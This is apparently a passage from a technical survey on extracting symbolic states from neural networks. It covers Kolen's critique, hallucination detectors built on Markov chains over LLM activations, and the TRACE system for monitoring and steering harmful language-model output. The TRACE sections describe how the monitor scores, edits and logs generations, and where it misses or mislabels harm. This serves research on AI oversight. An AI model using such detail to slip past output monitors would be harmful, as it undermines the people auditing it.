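Kolen's first reason is that two vectors are in the same state only if every possible future input produces the same outputs from both, and being close together now does not ensure this. He ran a network of three units from a thousand starting points, all within a ball of radius 0.01. After seven steps, the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the two outputs. After 50, they had spread over the whole region in which the network operates. Vectors that start in the same cell of such a network eventually separate, however small the cells are, so no finite set of cells captures its behaviour.

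The other reason applies even to orderly systems. Kolen imagines a dot on a spinning wheel and an observer who notes at regular intervals whether it is on the right (r) or the left (l). Each turn produces a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and their lengths differ by at most one. Wheels of different speeds together produce a language of such strings. Recognising it requires comparing two counts of unlimited size, which a machine with a stack for memory can do. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the strings contain three matching runs, and one stack is no longer enough. The language is now in a higher complexity class, even though the dot moves as before.

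The single cut at 0.8 had a similar effect on the one-neuron network. But that network does not have the first problem, because each step moves h towards about 0.96 or −0.96 and shrinks small differences.

One response was to make the states discrete during training, which Das and Mozer did by building an adaptive clustering step into the network. As with the codebook transformers, this gives definite states only in the modified network.

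Kolen allows an exception for engineers who want only the machine and will discard the network, since the network's inner workings then make no difference. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, use extraction in this way. They extract a controller from a network with a quantised bottleneck, combine it with a formal model of its surroundings, and use verification software to check a requirement such as "reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.9". If the check fails, the software returns a counterexample. Their method then gives the controller more memory or retrains the network, depending on how random the controller's choices are at the critical points. A successful proof covers only the extracted controller in the modelled surroundings.

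### Testing the clustering hypothesis

Whether ordinary training produces well-defined states is a question for experiment. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, trained 1,416 networks on 59 languages with known minimal machines, and analysed the 1,350 that were at least 80% accurate. They ran each network and its true machine on the same strings, so that every hidden vector came with the correct state. They then clustered the vectors without these labels and measured each cluster's *ambiguity*:

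ambiguity = −sum over true states of p × log p

Here p is the share of the cluster's vectors that belong to a given true state, and the base of the logarithm is the number of states in the true machine. Ambiguity is 0 when all the vectors in a cluster belong to one state and 1 when they are split evenly among all the states. If the machine has four states and a cluster contains nine vectors from one state and one from another, its ambiguity is 0.23.

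The results mostly support the hypothesis. K-means with eight times as many clusters as true states separated the states perfectly in 58% of the networks, and the average ambiguity, weighted by cluster size, was only 0.018. But ambiguity reached 0.67 in the worst network, and Muškardin and colleagues warn against relying on clustering alone in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. Mean shift, another clustering algorithm, separated the states perfectly in nearly 99% of networks at its finest setting, but it sometimes barely condensed the data, producing 1,500 clusters from about 2,500 vectors.

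GRU activations were the easiest to cluster and those of simple recurrent networks with ReLU were the hardest, perhaps because ReLU puts no upper limit on a unit's value. Ambiguity fell as accuracy rose in the tracked training runs.

This partly answers Kolen's objection that the states are just the observer's invention, since networks that learn a finite-state task well usually do arrange their vectors by state. However, Muškardin and colleagues could recognise a good clustering only because they had the true machine to compare it with. An auditor seldom has the true machine, and without it a poor clustering looks much like a good one.

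A network's states can also become less distinct as strings get longer. The eight-neuron networks that Omlin and Giles trained on 1,000 strings misclassified 0.84% of strings of up to 15 characters, but 4.6% of 100-character strings. In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), Omlin and Giles attribute such errors to unstable internal states and give a procedure for building a finite-state machine directly into the weights.

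### Which networks a finite machine can describe

No finite-state machine can check that brackets balance at every depth, because the number of open brackets can grow without limit and each number needs its own state. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, show that recurrent networks can learn to process languages of this type, and can generalise in ways that no finite-state machine could. A network on a real computer technically has finitely many states, since it stores numbers with limited precision, but 100 numbers of 32 bits each allow 2³²⁰⁰ combinations, which is far too many for an auditor to list.

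The network's architecture affects how well extraction can work. Merrill and Tsilivis cite theory and experiments suggesting that simple recurrent networks and GRUs behave like finite machines, whereas LSTMs can count. A finite machine extracted from an LSTM may therefore only approximate the network. The machines that Weiss and colleagues extracted followed the bracket rule to a nesting depth of eight, so an auditor could not use one to infer how the network handles deeper nesting.

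Longer training seems to help extraction. Merrill and Tsilivis extracted machines for Tomita 6 from the same network after two and after 20 rounds of training. The network was 100% accurate both times, but extracting the correct machine from the later version took far fewer sample strings. They suggest that the weights keep growing and push the units closer to −1 or 1, which merges redundant states. Marzouk conjectures almost the reverse, that finite machines best approximate networks whose weights are small in a certain sense, because such networks keep nearby vectors together.

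If the weight in the one-neuron network's formula were 0.5 instead of 2, h would shrink to less than 0.0004 in size within ten characters, making even and odd counts almost indistinguishable. Larger weights don't guarantee usable states either, since those in Kolen's chaotic network are also no greater than 2. Usable states depend on how a network's weights work together, and the only way to find out whether it has them is to attempt the extraction and test the machine on new, longer strings.

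All these methods also assume a hidden state of fixed size. The information available to a transformer grows with every token it reads, so models of its states cannot start from that assumption.

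## Following symbol sequences while a language model writes

A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so two answers that share a symbol at one point can continue quite differently. Fixed rules such as "state 4 plus input *a* leads to state 7" therefore don't suit transformers. Researchers have kept the rest of the old extraction method but replaced the rules with the probabilities that one symbol follows another in true and false answers, or in safe and harmful ones.

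### From activations to a chain of states

*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) began this line of work on language models. For each token, it records the outputs of the model's layers, which total 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers in Llama-7B. Principal component analysis compresses these to between 3 and 2,048 numbers. The method then either divides each remaining dimension into equal intervals, which together form a grid of cells, or groups the vectors into clusters. Each token's symbol, which the paper calls an abstract state, is the cell or cluster that its vector falls in. An answer of 20 tokens becomes a sequence of 20 symbols.

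The simplest model of such sequences is a *Markov chain*, a table that gives the probability of each next state for every current state. To estimate the probability of moving from state i to state j, the program divides the number of those moves in recorded texts by the number of all moves out of i. A *hidden Markov model* assumes that the symbols are imperfect signs of other states that nobody observes directly. A standard algorithm estimates how these hidden states follow each other and how often each one produces each symbol.

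To detect false answers, Song and colleagues assign each state the average truthfulness of the answers it occurred in, then score a new answer by averaging the values of its states. In their example, a model asked whether water vapour or air is denser wrongly picks water vapour. The state at the word "denser" has a value of 0.01, and the whole answer scores 0.04. To detect unfamiliar and manipulated inputs, they instead average the probabilities of the transitions between states, so a text with unusual transitions gets a low score. In one example, an ordinary sentence scored 0.78, and a sentence rewritten in the style of Shakespeare scored 0.34.

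Song and colleagues tried 180 combinations of settings on three language models. Depending on the model and task, the average AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, and the best combination reached between 0.65 and 0.90. These figures overstate the method's performance. The averages leave out the 36% to 80% of combinations whose chains showed no significant difference between normal and abnormal cases. The best of so many combinations will also tend to look better than it would on new data.

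### Scoring an answer with two chains

A year later, a team that included two of the same researchers turned the idea into a detector for false statements. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics*, call it PoLLMgraph. In its simpler version, they learn one Markov chain from true answers and another from false ones, then calculate which chain makes a new answer's sequence more probable:

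P(y | o₁ … oₙ) ∝ P(y) × P(o₁ | y) × P(o₂ | o₁, y) × … × P(oₙ | oₙ₋₁, y)

Here y is either "true" or "false", and each o is the state at one token. Suppose that there are three states, A, B and C, and that counting the moves in labelled answers gives these probabilities:

| Current state | True answers: next is A | B | C | False answers: next is A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
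| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Every answer starts in A, and a new one passes through A, B, C and C. The chain for true answers gives this sequence a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.012, and the chain for false answers gives it 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.072, which is six times as high. If half of all answers are false, the probability that this one is false is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.012), or 86%. If only a tenth are false, it is 40%. The order of the states also matters. If the answer passed through the same states in the order A, C, C and B, the sequence would be nine times as probable under the chain for false answers as under the chain for true ones.

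Real answers are longer, which makes the probabilities too extreme. If each of 50 moves multiplies the odds of "false" by only 1.1, the combined factor is 117, even though neighbouring tokens largely repeat the same evidence. The scores can still rank answers well, so AUROC can remain high.

### States or transitions?

Zhu and colleagues tested PoLLMgraph on four models with 13 billion parameters, using questions from TruthfulQA, which are designed to elicit common misconceptions, and HaluEval, another test set for false answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models. The first row uses the best earlier method for each model.

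| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 0.64–0.67 | 0.64–0.67 |
| PoLLMgraph with Markov chains | 0.64–0.73 | 0.62–0.69 |
| PoLLMgraph with a hidden Markov model | 0.83–0.88 | 0.71–0.75 |

Zhu and colleagues credit the improvement to information about how states change over time. Their own formula suggests otherwise. To score an answer with the hidden Markov model, they assume that each hidden state depends only on whether the answer is true, not on the hidden state before it. The probability of a sequence then simplifies to

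P(o₁ … oₙ | y) = product over tokens t of [ sum over hidden states s of P(s | y) × P(oₜ | s) ]

Each factor involves a single token, so shuffling the symbols would not change the score. Transitions still influence what the hidden states are, because the algorithm uses them to fit the model. But the version that scores the order of the states does much worse than the one that ignores it, so which states an answer visits seems to matter most.

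The number of probabilities to estimate may explain the gap. With the default 250 symbols, a Markov chain needs 62,500 transition probabilities for true answers and another 62,500 for false ones. The hidden Markov model has 100 hidden states, so it needs only 100 probabilities for each kind of answer. A small set of labelled answers gives far better estimates of 100 probabilities than of 62,500.

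The ranking was reversed in LUNA, where the five best settings for every task all used plain Markov chains. Song and colleagues score false answers by averaging over states, so for those answers at least, the result doesn't show that order matters. Order affects these scores only in the settings that use windows of two or three tokens. The two teams used different models and scoring rules, and neither team explains the disagreement.

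Zhu and colleagues report that PoLLMgraph worked well with only 82 labelled answers, a tenth of the data, and generally improved with more. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model labelled the answers as true or false, so the AUROCs measure agreement with that model. Performance fell when the test answers came from different categories or a different dataset than the labelled ones. After training on topics such as health and law, the detector had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.75 on other categories, such as misquotations and logical falsehoods. Training on HaluEval and testing on TruthfulQA gave 0.74 to 0.77.

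The method's mistakes suggest that it partly measures how unusual a text is. It flagged correct answers about Napoleon's height and about eating watermelon seeds. Zhu and colleagues attribute these errors to rare combinations of words. It did not flag the false statement that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, which a model had given as something only Trump fans know to be true.

If unusual wording is part of the signal, a detector that reads only the output might detect much of it too. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, point out that studies of internal states usually compare them with simple output-based detectors. They built a stronger output-based detector from all the output-side information available when the model answers. Adding hidden states to it raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. They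 did not test PoLLMgraph, but given these results, its lead over the methods in the table is only weak evidence that an auditor needs its symbols.

### Sorting reasoning steps into states

When a model writes out its reasoning in numbered steps, researchers can assign one symbol to each step instead of each token, which makes the argument easier to follow. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this with a matrix that summarises how the activations of all the tokens so far spread out in different directions. They keep its 64 largest eigenvalues, which measure the spread along the main directions, and use k-means to sort the steps into five states. They then read the steps in each state, name the state (for example, "problem framing" or "answer synthesis"), and estimate a Markov chain of the transitions between states.

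Yu and colleagues describe reasoning but do not test whether any state or transition is more common before a wrong answer. Even their description is open to doubt. The states tend to occur in a regular order, which they take as support for the names they gave them. But each step adds to the matrix, and adding a term of this kind can never reduce an eigenvalue. Later steps therefore have larger eigenvalues whatever they contain, so k-means would produce early and late clusters even if the steps had no distinct roles. The order is also odd in places, such as in one set of results where "scenario description" usually comes fourth out of five.

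Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Does It Think?*, do try to predict failure. They use almost the same clustering with seven states, and also measure what they call reasoning energy, which is how much the pattern of similarities among a step's tokens changes from each layer to the next, summed over the layers. A logistic regression uses seven statistics about energy, five about states (such as how often the reasoning returns to an earlier state) and the length of the text to predict whether the final answer is wrong.

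Wei and colleagues report F1 scores, which need a baseline for comparison. If a share p of the answers is wrong, flagging every answer as wrong gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). The last column below gives this baseline for four of their tests.

| Model | Test | Wrong answers | F1, states, energy and length | F1, length alone | F1, flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.9% | 0.621 | 0.617 | 0.620 |
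| Phi-4-mini | MuSiQue (multi-step facts) | 95.0% | 0.974 | 0.968 | 0.974 |
| Gemma-3-4B | MATH (harder mathematics) | 50.9% | 0.746 | 0.691 | 0.675 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 40.9% | 0.491 | 0.580 | 0.581 |

In 16 of the 18 combinations of model and test, the detector's F1 is within 0.02 of the F1 that flagging everything would get. Four methods based on the model's confidence scored exactly 0 on StrategyQA. Wei and colleagues attribute this to a basic limitation of those methods, but they chose each cutoff to maximise F1, and a cutoff low enough to flag everything would have scored about 0.5.

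The detector does better on average precision, which covers all cutoffs. It beat length alone in 14 of the 18 combinations. For Phi-4-mini on GSM8K, it scored 0.644, against 0.395 for length and 0.449 for guessing. The features therefore carry some information about errors. Wei and colleagues did not test the statistics about states separately, so this information may come entirely from the energy or the length. They also say that low energy is correlated with wrong answers, but that this doesn't show whether one leads to the other.

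*Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses three states: reflection, exploration and certainty. In correct reasoning, exploration leads to certainty with a probability of about 0.16, and certainty continues with a probability of about 0.37. In incorrect reasoning, exploration leads to certainty with a probability below 0.05, and certainty continues with a probability of about 0.18. If we multiply these probabilities, as in the three-state example, moving from exploration to certainty and staying there is more than six times as probable in correct reasoning (0.059 against less than 0.009).

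However, Jiang and colleagues don't use these probabilities to detect errors. Their detector, TRACED, measures how far the activations travel during the reasoning and how sharply they turn. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.87 across four models and six tests, but these results support continuous measurements, not symbols. An obvious next experiment is to score new reasoning with the two transition tables and compare the results with TRACED's.

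### A harm score for every code

The most complete attempt to use symbol sequences as a safeguard is *TRACE*, a different system with a similar name. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed it to detect harmful output before the model finishes writing it, redirect the model, and keep a record for later inspection. They tested it on three models with about 8 billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and InternLM3), using responses to two prompt sets, WildGuard and S-Eval. Each response has a single label, harmful or safe.

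TRACE leaves the language model unchanged and fits a codebook of 800 codes to activations from one of the model's layers. It trains the codebook as CLVQ-VAE does, but adds a penalty that pushes harmful and safe responses towards different codes. During generation, TRACE assigns each new token the code closest to its encoded activation.

Every code also has a harm score, which depends on the training responses in which it appears. If N responses contain the code, H of them are harmful, and r is the share of all training responses that are harmful, then

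p = (H + 10r) / (N + 10)

s = (p − r) / (1 − r) if p is at least r, and (p − r) / r if it is lower

The score s runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the code is as common in harmful responses as expected by chance. The terms with 10 in them pull the scores of rare codes towards 0. About a third of the training responses for Qwen on WildGuard are harmful. A code that appears in 50 responses, 40 of them harmful, has a p of 0.72 and a score of 0.58. A code that appears in only two responses, both harmful, has a p of 0.44 and a score of 0.17.

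Garg and colleagues call every code with a score above 0 harmful, however small the score. The label reflects which responses a code tends to appear in, so a code for numbered lists would count as harmful if dangerous instructions happened to use such lists more than other responses do.

### Risk that accumulates

The detector is a small recurrent network, a GRU, whose input at each token has four parts: a compressed version of the token's activation, a compressed version of the average activation for the token's code, the code's harm score, and a measure of how common the code is. At each token it produces a hazard q between 0 and 1. The running risk is

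R = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₜ)

If the first three hazards are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the risk rises from 0.1 to 0.28 and then to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. With a cutoff of 0.5, TRACE would raise the alarm at the third token, and the system could stop the response there.

The risk can never fall, so an early alarm stands even if a later passage makes clear that the response is harmless. Small hazards also add up, and a hazard of 0.001 at every token would push the risk above 0.5 after 700 tokens. Garg and colleagues found that most false alarms on S-Eval came from the longest fifth of the safe responses, although the same was true of a detector that doesn't add up hazards. They also warn that when an alarm goes off doesn't show where the harmful content begins, because the training labels apply only to whole responses.

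The other detector, Kelp, also reads activations through a recurrent network but uses no symbols. Its score is the highest probability of harm so far. The table compares the two detectors during generation, with a cutoff of 0.5 for both.

| Model | Prompts | F1, Kelp | F1, TRACE | False positives, Kelp | False positives, TRACE | AUROC, Kelp | AUROC, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | WildGuard | 0.803 | 0.837 | 7.5% | 4.5% | 0.975 | 0.976 |
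| Qwen3 | S-Eval | 0.896 | 0.935 | 10.9% | 7.9% | 0.959 | 0.983 |
| Llama 3.1 | WildGuard | 0.693 | 0.789 | 8.4% | 3.6% | 0.957 | 0.968 |
| Llama 3.1 | S-Eval | 0.919 | 0.961 | 12.2% | 2.7% | 0.978 | 0.994 |
| InternLM3 | WildGuard | 0.735 | 0.734 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.956 | 0.957 |
| InternLM3 | S-Eval | 0.904 | 0.918 | 7.8% | 4.2% | 0.983 | 0.989 |

TRACE has the higher F1 in five of the six rows, but some of its lead comes from the cutoff. For Qwen on WildGuard, the two detectors rank responses almost equally well, and a higher cutoff for Kelp would probably have closed much of the F1 gap. Garg and colleagues also had to rebuild Kelp because its paper and published code are inconsistent on several details, and some of their results differ from the originals.

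Kelp sometimes flags harmful responses earlier than TRACE. When Garg and colleagues set both methods' cutoffs for a 5% false-positive rate on validation data, Kelp's median alarm for InternLM on WildGuard came after 3.7% of the response, compared with 27.9% for TRACE. The two methods had almost the same recall.

### What the codes add to detection

Because the detector reads the continuous activation as well as the code, the list of codes isn't a full account of why it raised an alarm. Two responses with identical codes could get different risks. To measure how much each input matters, Garg and colleagues trained versions of the Qwen detector with one of them missing. These are the F1 scores during generation:

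| Detector's input | WildGuard | S-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Activation only | 0.844 | 0.934 |
| Code only | 0.795 | 0.916 |
| Both | 0.837 | 0.935 |

Adding the codes to the activation barely changes the detector's score, and on WildGuard it slightly lowers it. Garg and colleagues accept that the codes are not the main reason for the detector's accuracy, and value them for making the system easier to steer and audit. But if the detector does equally well without the codes, a record of them may describe something that did not affect its decision.

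The version that reads only codes doesn't have this problem, because the stored sequence determines all of its input. An auditor could rerun it from the log and get the same risk at every token. Reading only codes lowers F1 by about 0.04 on WildGuard and 0.02 on S-Eval, but the scores are still close to Kelp's on WildGuard and above Kelp's on S-Eval. That loss seems reasonable for a safeguard whose decisions someone may have to justify.

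The code-only detector's accuracy depends on training the codebook to separate harmful from safe responses, because codes that only summarise activations well are much less useful for detecting harm. Without the penalty that separates the two kinds of response, the detector's score on WildGuard dropped from 0.795 to 0.686.

### Editing towards a benign code

TRACE can also try to prevent harmful text. Before generation, it pairs each harmful code with the benign code whose average activation is closest, and calculates the difference between the two averages. Whenever a new token receives the harmful code, TRACE rotates the token's activation towards this difference while keeping its length the same. The size of the rotation is a share of the angle between them:

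share = λ × (the code's harm score / the highest harm score of any code)

The strength λ was 0.5 or 0.75 in the main tests. The edit affects which token the model predicts next, and TRACE then assigns a code to that token and repeats the process, whether or not the detector has raised an alarm.

A separate classifier judges whether each new response is harmful. Attack success here is the share of prompts whose new response is judged harmful, counting only prompts that originally led to a harmful response.

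| Model | Prompts | Attack success before | Attack success after | Safe prompts refused before | Safe prompts refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | WildGuard | 87.3% | 30.6% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3 | S-Eval | 63.4% | 6.2% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | WildGuard | 85.4% | 59.2% | 30.7% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | S-Eval | 76.6% | 11.0% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| InternLM3 | WildGuard | 84.1% | 43.5% | 23.3% | 23.4% |
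| InternLM3 | S-Eval | 79.5% | 24.9% | 50.2% | 51.4% |

Adding the same "refusal" direction to every activation cut attack success to zero but made the models refuse at least 92% of the safe prompts. Reminding the model in the prompt to behave responsibly did about as well as TRACE on WildGuard for Qwen and Llama, at 28.9% and 59.2%, but raised refusals of safe prompts by 5 to 8 percentage points.

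TRACE often edits safe responses, even though the refusal rate stays steady. For Qwen on WildGuard, it edited 1,081 of the 1,441 safe responses, while the detector raised an alarm on only 65. This gap is expected because any code with a score above 0 triggers an edit. TRACE edited about 11% of the tokens in safe responses and about 63% in harmful ones.

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop in attack success may also come from damaged text. They set limits on repetition, how improbable the new text is under the original model, the share of edited tokens, and how many safe responses the editing breaks. Three of the six settings in the table fall outside one of these limits. For Llama on WildGuard, the average share of distinct three-word sequences in a response was 0.39, below the minimum of 0.5. For InternLM on WildGuard, 26 of 200 safe responses that had passed the basic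 quality check failed it after editing.

The geometry of the edit may contribute to this. Suppose that a harmful code's average activation is (10, 1) and its benign partner's is (10, −1). Subtracting the harmful average from the benign one gives (0, −2), which lies about 96 degrees away from (10, 1). Rotating the harmful average by 30% of that angle gives roughly (9.3, −3.9), far past the benign average. A full rotation gives roughly (0, −10), which removes the first component that the two codes shared. Stronger edits lowered attack success further, but they usually broke more safe responses too.

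### Reading the stored record

TRACE stores the sequence of codes and the running risk for every response, and the harmful code and its benign target for every edit. To make this record readable, Garg and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to name the codes in the codebook fitted to Qwen on WildGuard. For each code, they gave Gemini 25 excerpts that ended at a token with that code and had it describe any recurring pattern and classify the content as harmful, benign or neutral. They repeated this three times with different samples and kept a code's name only if at least two of the three descriptions matched.

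Of the 800 codes, 796 were common enough to test. Gemini gave 422 of them (53%) a consistent name, and these codes cover 46.4% of the tokens in the test responses. Of the named codes, 32 were labeled "harmful", 126 benign and 234 neutral. The other 30 had no agreed safety label.

The next table shows how the codes in an average response divide among these groups. For responses that set off an alarm, it includes only the codes up to the alarm. Consecutive repeats of a code count once.

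| Outcome | Responses | Harmful | Benign | Neutral | No agreed safety label | No agreed name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 251 | 5.95% | 1.01% | 13.51% | 3.77% | 75.75% |
| Safe, flagged | 65 | 4.95% | 1.31% | 13.76% | 3.64% | 76.34% |
| Harmful, missed | 33 | 1.66% | 8.34% | 21.73% | 3.42% | 64.85% |
| Safe, not flagged | 1,376 | 0.23% | 26.60% | 27.63% | 3.89% | 41.65% |

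Codes named harmful are about 26 times as common in the first row as in the last. That comparison includes only responses the detector got right, and the detector uses the codes' harm scores, so some of the contrast follows from how the rows are defined. Grouping the responses by their true labels instead still gives a large difference, with about 5.5% for harmful responses and 0.4% for safe ones. Gemini was given neither the harm scores nor the detector's predictions, so this difference is good evidence that these 32 codes tend to accompany harmful text.

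The record is less helpful to an auditor investigating a particular alarm. The first two rows are nearly the same, so the mix of named codes hardly distinguishes a justified alarm from a false one. In both, about three quarters of the record has no agreed name, a much larger share than in safe responses that passed. The record can still suggest why a false alarm happened. Garg and colleagues found that false alarms often contained codes for instructions, teaching material or fiction, which also occur in harmful responses.

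The records of edits have the same gaps. TRACE made 462,924 edits in the test on Qwen and WildGuard, and 7.9% of them had names for both the source and the target. Only 79 of the 283 edited harmful responses contained an edit from a code with a harmful name to one with a benign name. The most common such pair went from "instructional guides for cyberattacks and data exploitation" to "information request refusal" and appeared in 30 responses. Another went from guides for illicit activities to "external source and regulatory citation", though it isn't obvious that moving towards that target would make a dangerous answer safe.

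Garg and colleagues caution that a code's name describes a recurring pattern but doesn't establish that the pattern caused a prediction or an edit. The record does show which code caused an edit, because the code alone determines whether TRACE intervenes and which target it uses, but the name may not describe what the code responds to. They also note that TRACE needs access to a model's activations, so outside auditors can't use it on most commercial systems, and that it hasn't been tested on other languages, larger models or other kinds of harm.

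## Do the symbols match the concepts a network uses?

Names like those Gemini wrote for TRACE's codes make a log readable, but each name also implies something about the network. An auditor who sees a code named "instructions for cyberattacks" will assume that it appears when a text contains such instructions. The auditor may also assume that changing the code would change what the model writes, but either assumption can be true without the other.

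### Four tests

| Test | Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | One symbol has one meaning | Count how often the concept is present when the symbol appears |
| Uniqueness | One meaning has one symbol | Count how often the symbol appears when the concept is present |
| Completeness | The symbols preserve the network's behaviour | Replace activations with versions rebuilt from the symbols and compare the answers |
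| Causal role | Changing a symbol changes behaviour as its meaning predicts | Swap the symbol inside the running network |

The first two checks, consistency and uniqueness, measure a symbol's precision and recall as a detector of the concept. If water appears on 100 screens of a game and symbol 7 appears on 40 screens, 36 of which show water, the symbol's consistency is 90% (36 of 40) and its uniqueness is 36% (36 of 100). Neither check measures whether the player's decisions depend on the symbol.

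Completeness is a property of a whole set of symbols, so a set could preserve a network's behaviour perfectly even if no symbol in it matched anything a person could name. The code swaps in the finite-state task tested whether the codes causally affected the network's behaviour.

### Codes in a game-playing agent

*The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) tested consistency in IRIS, an agent that learns to predict how its game will develop. IRIS describes each screen with codes from a codebook of 512. A decoder rebuilds the screen from the codes, and a transformer predicts the next codes. The researchers recorded 127,434 steps of play in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft.

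For each code on a screen, they made a heatmap with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate how much each part of an image matters. They cut out the regions with high values and checked whether the crops for one code resembled each other. They discarded the 90% of heatmaps that contained only zeros, which left 205,231 heatmaps covering 477 of the codes.

They compared the crops by turning each one into a vector with ResNet50, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. A code's score was the average cosine similarity between its crops' vectors and their mean. Most codes scored barely higher than random crops. A few had a clear subject, such as grass, water, stone or the numbers in the player's inventory. Even among the ten highest-scoring codes with at least 500 crops, only a handful formed tight clusters, and some formed several clusters, which suggests that those codes have more than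 one meaning.

The measure has two problems. ResNet50 was trained on photographs, while a crop from Crafter is a small patch of blocky pixels. If the network gives all such patches similar vectors, random crops will also score highly, and real differences between codes will be hard to detect. The score is also biased towards rare codes, because each crop contributes to the mean it is compared with. If n crops had nothing in common and their vectors were all at right angles, each would have a similarity of 1/√n to the mean, which is 0.5 for four crops and 0.04 for 500.

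Cropping also discards position. Eaton and colleagues noticed that the heatmaps for one code tended to cover the same part of the screen. A code that described whatever was in the lower left corner would have a consistent role, but its crops would vary, so it would get a low score. A code with an empty heatmap may still have had an influence that the method missed, because Grad-CAM normally keeps only positive contributions.

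Still, the negative result is probably right for most of the codes they could examine. The crops also looked mixed, and successive screens are so alike that a code's crops should resemble each other more than random ones do. Crafter allows a much better test because the game's program determines what fills every square of the map. Counting the materials under each code would measure consistency and uniqueness without ResNet50.

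Some combinations of codes were more consistent than single codes. For example, when codes 344 and 424 appeared together, the crops for each code were very similar. But all these cases came from one episode of play, and the pair appeared on only about 0.1% of screens.

Eaton and colleagues trace the problem to training. IRIS learns to rebuild the whole screen from all its codes together, and every encoded vector depends on the whole screen, so nothing in training encourages it to reserve a code for one object. They conclude that a codebook alone does not make a network interpretable. One counterexample is enough to support this conclusion, but it doesn't show how often codebooks fail. They also did not test whether changing a code would alter the agent's play.

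### Names from measured properties

A program can describe images with exact measurements and search for a rule that fits a neuron, instead of comparing image crops by eye or with another network. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, used this approach on image classifiers that seem to rely on backgrounds. An earlier study gave such classifiers only a 20-by-20-pixel patch of each image, usually containing little or none of the plant. They still averaged 91% accuracy on WeedCrop, a set of crop and weed pictures, compared with 50% for guessing.

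Dalal and colleagues calculated 338 properties of each patch, including measures of edges, texture and shape. They turned these measurements into symbols by dividing the range of each property into intervals. For example, a value of 0.1225 from a Gabor filter, which responds to stripes of a certain width and direction, falls in the interval from 0.105 to 0.150. They stored these facts in an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of classes and relations that a program can reason with.

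In the next step, *concept induction*, a program searches for a logical expression that is true of each neuron's positive examples and false of its negative ones, such as "has a Gabor value in this interval". Positive examples are patches that activate the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum, and negative examples are patches that activate it above zero but to at most 20% of its maximum.

Dalal and colleagues validated each expression by comparing the neuron's activation on new patches that fitted it and new patches that didn't. They required a statistically significant difference and a Cliff's delta of at least 0.33. Cliff's delta is the chance that a fitting patch activates the neuron more than a non-fitting one, minus the chance of the reverse. A delta of 0.33 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67, which is a modest standard for accepting an expression as a neuron's name.

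The program found an expression for 77,027 of the 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of properties. Dalal and colleagues could test 48,013 of these expressions and validated 13,164, or 27.4% of those tested. The average validation rate was 40.2% in the middle layers, 26.9% in the layers after those and 12.0% in the deep layers. Edge properties had the highest rate, at 64.5%, but the team tested them only in middle layers because a language model chose which properties to test at each depth. Tamura texture measures, such as coarseness, were the only strong family tested at all three depths, and their rate fell from 55.2% to 33.6%. A low rate is not evidence that the deep neurons have no meaning, because they may respond to things that this vocabulary doesn't describe.

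The validation rates did not follow the strength of the bias towards backgrounds. The share of significant pairs in this table comes from adding up the published counts for each set of images.

| Images | Patch accuracy above guessing | Tested pairs that were significant | Tested pairs validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 41.1 points | 29.1% | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 points | 38.9% | 22.0% |
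| Cassava | 13.6 points | 53.7% | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 points | 54.8% | 40.5% |
| Oxford flowers | 0.7 points | 47.4% | 28.0% |

Cassava ranks second by significant pairs but last by validated ones, so the ranking depends on the criterion. In WeedCrop, all but one of the significant pairs also met the effect-size requirement, perhaps because its samples were so small that only large differences reached significance. Differences in validation rates may therefore partly reflect differences in sample size. An auditor could not have identified the most biased classifier by counting how many neurons in each had validated names.

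Names from concept induction have an exact meaning that anyone can check, unlike names written by a language model. But few people would call "a Gabor value between 0.105 and 0.150" a concept. The method also shows only that a property accompanies a neuron's activation. Dalal and colleagues make no claim about what causes the classifiers' decisions, and suggest altering the properties in the images to find out.

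### Replacing activations with a formula

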